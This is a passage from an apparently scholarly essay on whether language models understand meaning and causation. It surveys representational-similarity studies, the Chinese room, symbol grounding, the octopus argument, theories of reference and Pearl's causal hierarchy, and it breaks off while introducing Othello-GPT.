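*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from several families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for untrained models with the same designs. The trained models also scored lower in a comparison of each problem's five nearest neighbours, at 0.435 compared with 0.592.

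Untrained models can't solve these problems, so a high similarity score alone doesn't show that two models share any understanding. The problems came from four tests with different formats, and even random layers may produce similar activity for questions that look alike. This could explain much of the agreement, but Usama and Chang didn't test it.

The scores don't establish their conclusion that much of the similarity between trained models comes from architecture. Training could have replaced the similarity that the models started with. Two blank notebooks are identical, and they become less alike when two students take notes on the same lecture, but what the notebooks then have in common comes from the lecture. To see how much of the models' similarity is learned, researchers would have to change what the models learn from while keeping their designs the same. Zeyu Li and colleagues did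 this in 2025 and reported that models became more alike when their training data or tasks overlapped more.

Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830). This is a difficulty for the idea that models converge because they represent reality correctly. Mathematics was an exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. The models were also more alike in their earlier layers (0.875) than in the later ones that prepare an answer (0.274).

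They also tested whether models share an internal sign that an answer is correct. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether its answer was correct, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of the activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. Because the probe is so weak, the models may instead share very little of this information.

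Whether training makes language models more or less alike may depend on the measure. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared one pair of small models before and after training. CKA fell from about 0.8 to about 0.01, while agreement on nearest neighbours rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. He attributes the fall in CKA to a few units with extremely high activity, which can dominate it. The result conflicts with Usama and Chang's nearest-neighbour scores, but it comes from one pair of models and a short list of words.

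Cárdenas Piepereit also ran a stricter test of whether one model could use another's representation. He trained a small network to translate activity from one model into the form used by another. For three pairs of models, the translated activity identified the right question out of 20 between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. He then inserted the translated activity into the second model while it was writing. In one pair, the resulting text pointed to the right question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when he inserted activity from a different question. In the other two pairs, the insertion had no detectable effect, even though the translation was equally accurate.

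## Whether patterns in text can carry meaning

Translating one model's activity into another's form can show that the models have something in common, but not that the activity of either is about anything. Many critics think that a system trained only on patterns in text means nothing by its words, however well it uses them. Three well-known thought experiments present this objection, but they differ on the source of the problem: computation of any kind, symbols defined only by other symbols, or training data that contain only text.

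### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for handing back certain characters in response to others, which he recognises only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the characters he hands back "answers". If the rules are good enough, the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also ask him questions in English, which he answers just as well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

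His example of such a program came from Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

The Chinese room argument has two premises. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. The man in the room runs the program but doesn't understand Chinese. So running the program isn't enough, and a better program wouldn't help, because he could follow it in the same way.

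Better training data wouldn't help either. A trained network's weights and the arithmetic that uses them are also a program that someone could carry out on paper. At one multiplication per second without a break, a person working through GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights would need about 48 years to produce one token. The argument is therefore aimed at computation itself, whatever the design or dataset. Searle even considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that stood in for the cells, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

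Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He held that the brain's physical processes cause *intentionality*, the property of being about something, and that any other machine would need equivalent causal powers to have it. He argued that a program can't supply these powers, because the same program can run on things that lack them.

According to the best-known reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the system would be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

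This answer assumes that nothing in the man can understand Chinese unless he does. Suppose the rules he memorised encode a chess program. He could win games without knowing he was playing chess, but that wouldn't show that nothing in his head was working out good moves. Searle could reply that working out moves isn't understanding chess. The dispute would then be about whether the right internal process amounts to understanding, which the man's ignorance doesn't settle.

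In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that the Chinese room story persuades us partly because we picture a fixed rulebook, in which the characters for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relationship unless someone writes one in. A neural network learns its own rules and represents related words in related ways. This difference may explain why the room seems unlike a modern model, but it doesn't answer the argument, which applies to every program, whether its rules are written or learned. Kim accepts that the argument's form may survive and claims only that its central assumption now needs separate support.

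### Adding a camera

Another reply has the computer control a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things around it. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the camera's signals are only more symbols to him. Searle added that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding.

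A brain, however, also receives only signals. The optic nerve carries electrical pulses, and they would be the same if a computer sent them to a brain in a vat. A cell in the visual cortex responds to the pulses that reach it, whatever their source. If receiving only signals made understanding impossible, people couldn't understand anything either.

This rejoinder shows that we can't dismiss the camera just because its output reaches the program as signals. It doesn't refute Searle's main claim, because he attributed human understanding to the brain's causal powers, not to its input. But he didn't identify the powers that matter. He compared the question of which materials have them to whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which is an empirical question. Biologists can measure whether a leaf has produced sugar, but nobody has a comparable test for intentionality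 that is independent of behaviour and internal structure. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could discover which materials have the right powers.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) agreed that manipulating symbols is not enough, but he thought the right kind of sensory connection could supply what is missing. He asked how someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts using their own language, word frequencies and guesses about what people at the time wrote about. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, even with all of Chinese literature to read, and a text-only language model is in much the same position.

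His main premise is that a definition conveys meaning only to someone who already knows what some of its words mean. If "zebra" means a horse with stripes, a person who can recognise horses and stripes could recognise the first zebra they saw. Without such a starting point, a reader can only move from one symbol to the next. A fairly small number of starting points may be enough. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others analysed several dictionaries and found that about 1% of the words could define all the rest, directly or through other definitions.

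Harnad proposed grounding the first words in two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. The first preserves the form of the sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and lets us compare one horse with another. The second keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else. He suggested that neural networks could learn these features and so connect the name "horse" to horses.

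Harnad was therefore criticizing a type of design, the *symbol system*, in which explicit rules combine symbols according to their shapes alone. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems. A text-only language model falls between his categories, because it is a network but receives only symbols. It could learn the features that distinguish horses only if its input contained horses in some form. For such a model, his objection is about the data, so adding pictures should partly answer it. Leading models now learn from images and recordings, which gives them part of what Harnad asked for. Searle's argument would still apply to them, because the pictures reach the program as numbers.

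### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They defined form as the observable marks of language, such as letters on a page, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that no learner can recover what people intend to communicate from data that contain only the marks.

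In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the speakers. It can imitate small talk for a long time. But then the other speaker asks about building a coconut catapult, and later asks for urgent help against a bear. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at these requests because it has never observed the things the words refer to.

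The coconut and bear examples test practical knowledge as well as understanding of words. Many people who know what a catapult is couldn't explain how to build one, and the octopus has read only two people's letters, so its failure to give useful advice doesn't show that it can't connect words to things. A learner that had read engineering manuals could give better advice, and current language models can usually suggest a workable design. But good advice doesn't show that a learner makes this connection either, because it could give the same advice without it.

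*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the octopus argument to the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between *linguistic meaning*, which is what an expression means in the language regardless of who uses it, and *speaker meaning*, which is what someone wants to communicate on a particular occasion. The sentence "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but a guest who says it may want somebody to close a window. Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intentions, so their argument applies most directly to speaker meaning. A system might fail to learn what the guest wants and still learn a good deal about what the sentence means in English.

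The objection also depends on whether "meaning" is inferential or referential. A learner that knows a car is a vehicle can infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, even if it can't connect "car" to any actual car. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks it would be odd to deny that language models learn this inferential kind of meaning. Models are too small to store all their training text, so they have to generalise, and they make such inferences about sentences they have never encountered. He suspects that many critics who say models have no meaning at all really mean that they lack reference. He also quotes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's observation that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. Inferential meaning may be nearly all the meaning that a word like "although" has.

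### What text reveals about inference

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on Java programs, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, and asked whether it could learn what they do. Real code contains some clues, because programmers often add lines that check whether two expressions have the same value, such as 2 + 3 and 5. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) call such clues *assertions* and study how much a learner could recover from them.

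They didn't require the learner to find out what an expression stands for. It only had to *emulate* meaning, by giving two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same value. If $[\![x]\!]$ is the value of an expression $x$ and $\mu(x)$ is the learner's representation of it, then

$$\mu(x) = \mu(y) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad [\![x]\!] = [\![y]\!].$$

Patterns in text can carry meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, and if the learner can find out which pairs of expressions people would assert to be equal. The learner can put all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression equal to it. If "5" comes before "2 + 3" and "4 + 1", all three might be represented by "5".

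Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. For example, the expressions "*n* is greater than a billion" and "false" have the same value for every whole number *n* from 1 to a billion, but differ after that. A learner that has only seen cases where they match can't tell whether they will differ later, while someone who knew what "greater than" means would know at once. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of languages with this kind of dependence, emulation is uncomputable, so no program could do it for every language in the class, whatever its architecture or amount of training.

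Natural languages have many expressions like this, including "I", "here" and "the president". But the theorem only rules out perfect emulation across a whole class of languages, so a learner might still approximate one of them well. Ordinary text also gives learners more than statements that two things are equal. Even the positive result concerns only inferential meaning. A learner that groups "2 + 3" with "4 + 1" has discovered that they are equal, but it hasn't connected either to five apples.

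A later result gave text more credit. In 2022 William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen considered *entailment*, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". They assumed that writers follow a principle from Grice and avoid adding sentences that tell the reader nothing new. After "Rex is a poodle", the sentence "Rex is a dog" is then as redundant as it would be after "Rex is a dog" itself. For a model that has learned the probabilities of such text perfectly, they proved that a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when

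$$\frac{P(y \text{ comes next} \mid x)}{P(\text{the text stops} \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \text{ comes next} \mid y)}{P(\text{the text stops} \mid y)}.$$

Suppose that after writing "Rex is a dog", writers repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop there. If they always avoid redundancy to the same degree, they will also add "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" once for every 1,000 times they stop. They will add it more often after "Rex is a pet", because the reader learns something new from it. The ratios therefore show which sentence entails which, although nobody has told the model what a poodle is.

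In 2024 Merrill, Linzen and colleagues tried a similar test on real language models with several sets of natural sentences. The test identified entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly. The theory predicted that entailed sentences would be relatively less likely to come next, but they were relatively more likely. The researchers concluded that the original assumption didn't account for how often people repeat themselves, especially when they explain something. For example, a writer who has described all the evidence may still add the conclusion, even though an attentive reader could work it out.

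The reversal makes the proof a poor description of how people write, but it doesn't undermine the more general point that what people write after a sentence carries information about what that sentence entails. If entailed sentences were just as likely as others, the test would have failed in both directions. Models trained to predict text learn some of this information.

### Building a dictionary without examples

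Reference is harder to get from text, but Søgaard argues that models acquire some of it too. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words used in similar ways usually get nearby points. Researchers have made one set of points from text in one language and another set from text in a second language, then produced a bilingual dictionary by matching the two arrangements. They used no translations or pairs of words known to have the same meaning.

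Here is a small version, with four English words and four words from an invented language. For simplicity, each language has only one dimension.

| Word | Position | Distances to the other three words |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1, 3, 7 |
| dog | 1 | 1, 2, 6 |
| horse | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| car | 7 | 4, 6, 7 |
| mip | 10 | 1, 3, 7 |
| sul | 7 | 2, 3, 4 |
| tor | 3 | 4, 6, 7 |
| vek | 9 | 1, 2, 6 |

The distances between the words show that "mip" must be "cat", "vek" "dog", "sul" "horse" and "tor" "car". Of the 24 ways to pair the words, only this one preserves every distance. Matching words by their positions would not work, because the second scale starts at a different point and runs in the opposite direction. For example, "car" and "sul" are both at 7, but "sul" is "horse".

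The method works only if the arrangement is lopsided. If "car" were at 4 instead of 7, the English words would be at 0, 1, 3 and 4, which looks the same from either end. "Cat" and "car" would both be at distances of 1, 3 and 4 from the other words, and "dog" and "horse" would both be at distances of 1, 2 and 3. If the other language had the same arrangement, two dictionaries would fit perfectly, and one would translate "cat" as "car". More text wouldn't help, because the distances are already right. Four words at the corners of a square have eight equally good pairings, and four words all the same distance apart have 24.

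Near symmetry is also a problem. With "car" at 4.2, the wrong dictionary matches two of the six distances exactly and is off by only 0.2 on the other four. If the measurement errors are larger than that, the wrong dictionary may fit better than the right one.

A real vocabulary has thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions, so exact symmetry is unlikely, but nobody could check every pairing. A method that Mikel Artetxe and colleagues published in 2018 starts by comparing each word's pattern of similarities, much as in the table. This gives a rough dictionary that pairs points $x_i$ in one language with points $y_i$ in the other. The method then finds the rotation or reflection $W$ that makes

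$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. It uses the improved fit to make a better dictionary, and repeats these two steps.

Methods of this kind worked well for pairs such as English and Spanish but could fail for less similar languages, such as English and Finnish. The algorithm used to produce the points also matters. In 2018 Mareike Hartmann and colleagues found that one method could match two sets of points for English words when the same algorithm had produced both sets, but not when different algorithms had. A simple transformation between the sets existed even in the second case, but the algorithms' different biases can prevent the method from finding it.

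In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar with newer models that represent whole passages of text as points. They trained a translator that turns one model's points into another's, without any pairs of points known to represent the same passage. The translator worked between models with different architectures and training data. An attacker who stole only the points from a database could use such a translator to learn about the documents behind them.

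### What a matching dictionary proves

Søgaard argues that researchers couldn't have extracted such dictionaries if models had learned only how words relate to one another, so the models must have learned something about reference.

The first of these claims is doubtful. The method uses only relations between words, so it should work whenever those relations are similar enough in both languages. They often are, because speakers of both languages live with many of the same things, such as cats and cars. We can learn from the invented dictionary that "mip" means cat only because we already know what "cat" means. This corresponds to Harnad's difficult case, learning Chinese as a second language. The method shows that structure can carry reference from a language that has it to one that doesn't, but it doesn't explain how the first language got it.

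Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of reference. *Weak* reference connects words to some other representation of the world, such as pictures or recordings of brain activity, while *strong* reference connects them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind. A match between words and photographs would be stronger evidence of reference than a match between two languages, because photographs are causally connected to the things they show. Bender and Koller imagined a related test. A model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping. If the structures of text and photographs were similar enough, the model could in principle match them by itself.

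Current evidence doesn't show that representations of words and pictures are similar enough to be matched by structure alone. In tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis, vision and language models agreed on broad categories but much less on finer details. A learner relying only on structure might connect animal words to animals but confuse dogs with wolves. Researchers can also use labelled pairs to fit the map between words and pictures. A good fit still shows that the two spaces have similar shapes, but the labels supply the connection.

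Philosophers have also asked whether shared structure could determine what words refer to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued against a theory of Bertrand Russell's on the grounds that any large enough collection of things can have any structure if we may choose which relations count. For example, we can label four stones A, B, C and D and declare that the "distance" between A and B is 1, between A and C is 3, and so on. We can choose these distances so that the stones have the same structure as the words "cat", "dog", "horse" and "car", but nobody would conclude from this that "cat" refers to stone A.

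Søgaard replies that a model's measure of distance is fixed, so we can't choose it to suit ourselves, and that a world model must use recognisable relations such as distance in space or time. The second point matters more, because Newman's objection relies on our freedom to choose relations among the things words refer to, and a fixed measure of distance between words inside the model doesn't remove that freedom. Requiring recognisable relations removes most of it, but then structure alone isn't enough, because we also have to explain why those relations are the ones that count.

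A match in structure may carry meaning because the system uses it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that such a match gives a system's states content if it directly helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. Søgaard thinks language models meet this condition, because they draw inferences from the relations between points in their representation space, and models whose structure more closely matches that of other languages or databases of facts tend to perform better. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's condition is too permissive. Many different matches may help explain the same success, and choosing the simplest explanation is a decision scientists make, not a fact about the system.

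Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a puzzle from Jerry Fodor to make a related objection. Suppose a state inside a system usually occurs when there is a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and misrepresents the horse. But if it means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light" and never misrepresents anything. Two networks could have exactly the same state and respond to the same horses in the same way, and we still wouldn't know which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren conclude that agreement between models is not enough to show what they represent.

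### Reference outside the system

Many philosophers have concluded that nothing inside a speaker fixes reference on its own. The classic argument is a 1975 thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, the clear liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain is not H₂O but a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knows the chemistry, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth have all the same thoughts and habits. Putnam held that the first person's word "water" refers to H₂O and the duplicate's to XYZ. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the duplicate can't be quite exact, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

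Suppose writers on both planets had produced exactly the same text by 1750, and a language model was trained on each planet's text. If the two models had the same architecture and the same random starting weights, they would end up with identical weights. According to Putnam's view, if their words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in one and to XYZ in the other. Only the origin of the text differs, so this difference in reference can't be explained by the architecture, the learned representation or the data, if data means strings of characters.

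Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Many people have heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. If "Peano" referred to whoever best fits what people believe, these people would be talking about Dedekind without realising it. Kripke held that they are talking about Peano, because their use of the name leads back to him through a chain of speakers. So a model that associated "Peano" only with the axioms could still refer to Peano, even if its representation fit Dedekind better.

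Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. A model learns from text that people wrote to talk about actual things, so the text is more than a set of shapes. If a person can refer to Peano after overhearing the name, a model's lack of direct contact with Peano doesn't by itself prevent it from referring to him. The harder question is whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain of use. Critics can argue that a model has no such intentions. Defenders can reply that it continues the existing use reliably and, unlike the aardvark's owner, has no competing use for the name.

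The words in a printed book can refer to things even though the book understands nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald consider whether language models are similar, so that their output gets its meaning from the text they copy and recombine. They find a difficulty for this view when a model coins a name for something and uses it consistently, because no earlier writer's use of that name can explain what it refers to. Kim mentions a similar distinction by Emma Borg, who argues that a model's sentences have real content because they belong to an existing practice, but that this is different from the model having thoughts of its own.

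Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever gave an account of this kind in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, with the example of a network that estimates financial risk. As Søgaard describes it, the meaning of the label "high risk" depends partly on the people who label the training cases, the score that compares the network's output with those labels, and the use of that score to adjust the weights. An engineer who examined only the finished weights would not see these factors.

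Søgaard objects that such theories make understanding too easy, because a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same causal connections to its training text as a good model. He also compares two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has learned a connection between slamming and doors, and the other because it has learned a useless one between Benny and doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better, but nothing in the history of the text explains why.

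This is a good objection to treating reference as the whole of understanding, but a much weaker one to a causal theory of reference, because both models' word "door" could refer to doors even if only one of them understood much about doors. People's words work like this too. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart.

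### Identical weights and different histories

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that what a state refers to depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, a state inside a network could have the function of carrying information about doors if training preserved the state because carrying that information was useful. This would also help with Fodor's puzzle. If a state survived because it detected dogs, then it malfunctions when a horse in poor light triggers it.

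But training to predict text might give a model's internal states only functions that concern text. Mollo and Millière therefore attach special importance to later training on human feedback, in which people reward answers partly for being true or helpful. According to Søgaard, Mollo, Millière and Patrick Butlin conclude that language models can refer to things after this training but not before it.

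Søgaard finds this absurd. Suppose the original model already answers so well that the feedback doesn't change its weights. The chatbot and the original are then identical, but on this view only the chatbot refers to anything. If other people download both files and repeatedly copy them, there will eventually be thousands of identical models, some of which refer and some of which don't, depending on which file they came from.

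Two identical things can, however, differ because of their histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even though nobody could tell by examining it. Similarly, two identical models may differ in what their words refer to, but they must be equally able to draw good inferences. The case seems absurd mainly if "understanding" means this ability, and much less so if it means reference. Butlin or Mollo and Millière could also say that feedback gave the chatbot no new functions if it never changed or preserved anything in the chatbot.

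The theories therefore disagree about what happens when two systems have identical weights but different histories:

| What gives a system's words their reference | Two systems with identical weights |
|---|---|
| A match between internal structure and the world | The same reference, at least if both are in the same surroundings |
| A causal chain back to things | Different reference if their training text came from different things, as on Twin Earth |
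| Deference to a community | Different reference if they belong to communities that use a word differently |
| Functions acquired through training | Different reference if training selected the same states for different reasons |

Searle's view doesn't fit into the table, because for him the weights are only a program, and whether either system means anything would depend on the machine that runs it.

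The network mentioned earlier, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 example of "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a man created when lightning strikes a swamp. Theories that rely on past selection imply that Swampman at first has no thoughts about anything, although he behaves just like the man. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this result but thinks Swampman would acquire meaningful states as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. The chance network might do the same if someone used it and trained it on the results. A network with frozen weights presumably couldn't learn this way, though it might still adapt within a long conversation.

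Søgaard concludes that both internal structure and external history contribute to reference. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colour words and history for proper names. This is plausible, because colours form a pattern that a learner could match with experience, while nothing about the structure of someone's beliefs determines which of two very similar people named James they mean. A model could therefore have a good grasp of some words because of structure and refer with others because of history, so a single verdict on whether text can carry meaning would be misleading.

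## Whether correlations can teach how the world works

Someone who accepts that text can carry meaning may still doubt that it can teach causes. A barometer usually falls before a storm, so a learner with enough weather records can use one to predict the other. But it can't learn from them whether pushing the needle down by hand would bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that neural networks, because they fit curves to data, learn which things go together but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. Freeborn, who lists Pearl among the sceptics about deep learning, doesn't claim that his own four conditions for understanding are enough for the causal explanations science aims at.

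### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- *Seeing*: how likely is $Y$ if we observe $X$? The notation is $P(Y \mid X)$.
- *Doing*: how likely is $Y$ if we set $X$ ourselves, whatever would normally have determined it? The notation is $P(Y \mid do(X))$.
- *Imagining*: given what actually happened, what would have happened if $X$ had been different?

Suppose two houses each have a left lamp and a right lamp. Let $X = 1$ if the left lamp is on and $Y = 1$ if the right one is. In the wired house, a fair coin toss sets the left lamp, and a wire makes the right lamp match the left. In the unwired house, a hidden coin toss sets both lamps, and no wire connects them.

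| | Wired house | Unwired house |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | half the time | half the time |
| Both lamps off | half the time | half the time |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone watching from the street sees the same thing at both houses. But if they went in and switched the left lamp on by hand, the right lamp would always come on in the wired house, and would be on only half the time in the unwired one.

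Any system that receives the same observations from both houses has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Watching for longer or using a better learner doesn't help, and the same limit applies to a child at the window and to a transformer. A learner that assumes there are no hidden causes will be right about the wired house, but it didn't get that assumption from what it saw there.

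Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a large trial half the patients recover with a pill and half recover without it. The trial would give this result if the pill does nothing, but also if it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. So we can't learn from the trial whether a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it. She would have if the pill does nothing, but not if it cures some people and harms others.

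In work first circulated in 2020, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the levels above it unanswered. Exceptions exist, but choosing a system's probabilities at random from a continuous range has zero probability of producing one.

The theorem applies to data without further assumptions. Suppose a neighbour can see the coin $U$ in the unwired house, and a loose connection sometimes makes the left lamp disagree with it. If nothing else affects both lamps, the neighbour can calculate

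$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \sum_u P(Y=1 \mid X=1, U=u)\,P(U=u) = 1\cdot\tfrac12 + 0\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.5.$$

This answer is right, even though the neighbour never touched a lamp. But it depends on the assumption that nothing else affects both lamps, which the neighbour can't confirm by watching. Pearl's objection is therefore correct about data gathered only by watching. It applies to networks only if they have no other kind of data and no suitable assumptions.

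### Reading about other people's experiments

Language models do have another kind of data, because people write about what they have done. Repair manuals, clinical trials and recipes all describe what happened after somebody changed something. If a text about the unwired house says "I switched on the left lamp and the right one stayed off", a model that learns to predict such sentences has to treat the two houses differently. It is still learning correlations, but between words for actions and words for their results.

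Critics reply that such a model may only be repeating causal facts that people discovered. Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" in 2023 for this reason. A model that only repeats such facts could report that smoking causes cancer but couldn't find out what an unfamiliar switch does.

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested something close to this in the same year. They distinguished *passive* learning, in which the learner has no control over its data, from *observational* data, in which nobody intervenes. A passive learner can still receive records of somebody else's experiments. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert who first experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves in the test, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred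 in their training data. They had learned a strategy for finding causes from the records. The researchers also found that language models could apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

This result answers the claim that passive training can produce only repetition. It doesn't get around the hierarchy theorem, because the agents had to run experiments during the test to learn about the new links. A model that has learned how to experiment but can't touch the lamps has no more information about them than someone who only watches them.

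### What a competent agent must know

Another reply is a 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Better decisions require a more accurate model.

A simplified example shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether the right lamp will be on. The experimenters tell it that someone will switch the left lamp on by hand, except that with probability $q$ they will smash the right lamp instead. If $p$ is the probability that switching on the left lamp leaves the right one on, a good agent bets on "on" as long as $(1-q)\,p > \tfrac12$. It therefore changes its bet at

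$$q = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

In the wired house, where $p = 1$, the agent changes its bet at $q = 0.5$. In the unwired house, where $p = 0.5$, it bets on "off" as soon as there is any risk of smashing. The experimenters can work out $p$, which is a fact at the level of doing, by raising $q$ and noting when the agent changes its bet. An agent without this information in some form couldn't change its bet at the right point.

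The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do nearly as well as possible under interventions on all the relevant variables, and the experimenters must tell it about each change. Its decision must not affect the things it is uncertain about, just as a bet doesn't affect the lamps. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in every case.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts, and experimenters ask an agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, opening the door more than $k$ times or opening it at most $k$ times. As $k$ increases, a good agent will switch from the first goal to the second at about 70, which reveals how often the door opens. An agent that can reach many such multi-step goals must therefore contain a model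 of how its environment responds to actions, and longer goals make the model more precise. An agent that only ever pursues immediate goals needs no such model. Few real environments meet the theorem's assumptions, which are that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other.

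Both theorems assume a competent agent, so they don't show that any particular system meets that condition. They also don't show what form the agent's model takes. The information is in the agent's choices, so an impossibly large table of the right choices for every goal would satisfy the theorems as well as an explicit model of the world would. But the theorems do undermine the idea that a system could handle every change of circumstances perfectly while knowing only correlations.

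### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning, now part of how leading models are trained, lets a learner produce its own data. If the learner switches the left lamp on and off at random, the hidden coin no longer influences $X$, so any remaining connection between the lamps must come from the wire. A few minutes of switching can show whether the wire exists, which years of watching could not, because in the unwired house the right lamp would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten random settings of the left one.

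A learner has to treat its own actions correctly to benefit from this. A model trained on records from the unwired house has learned that the right lamp is on whenever the left one is. If it switches the left lamp on and treats that action as another observation, it will wrongly conclude that the right lamp is on too. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues called such mistakes delusions and showed that a model can avoid them by treating its actions as interventions.

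Acting also teaches a learner only about the things it can act on. A model trained by running code can discover what happens when it deletes a line, but not what happens when a patient stops taking a drug. It may also fail to learn this from records of doctors' decisions. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and didn't record how ill they looked, the drug can seem to do harm.

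A system doesn't need a neural design to benefit from acting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first AI system to control laboratory equipment to 1990. A later machine called Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King notes that a machine that controls instruments can collect the observations it needs, whereas earlier discovery programs mostly had to work with existing data.

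### A game board inside a network

Some systems may fail to learn how a world works even when their data contain everything they need. Games are useful for testing this because nothing is hidden. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the whole board, but a square's colour may have changed several times since someone played there.

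In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT on such lists. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each playable square, with no information about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the untrained network.

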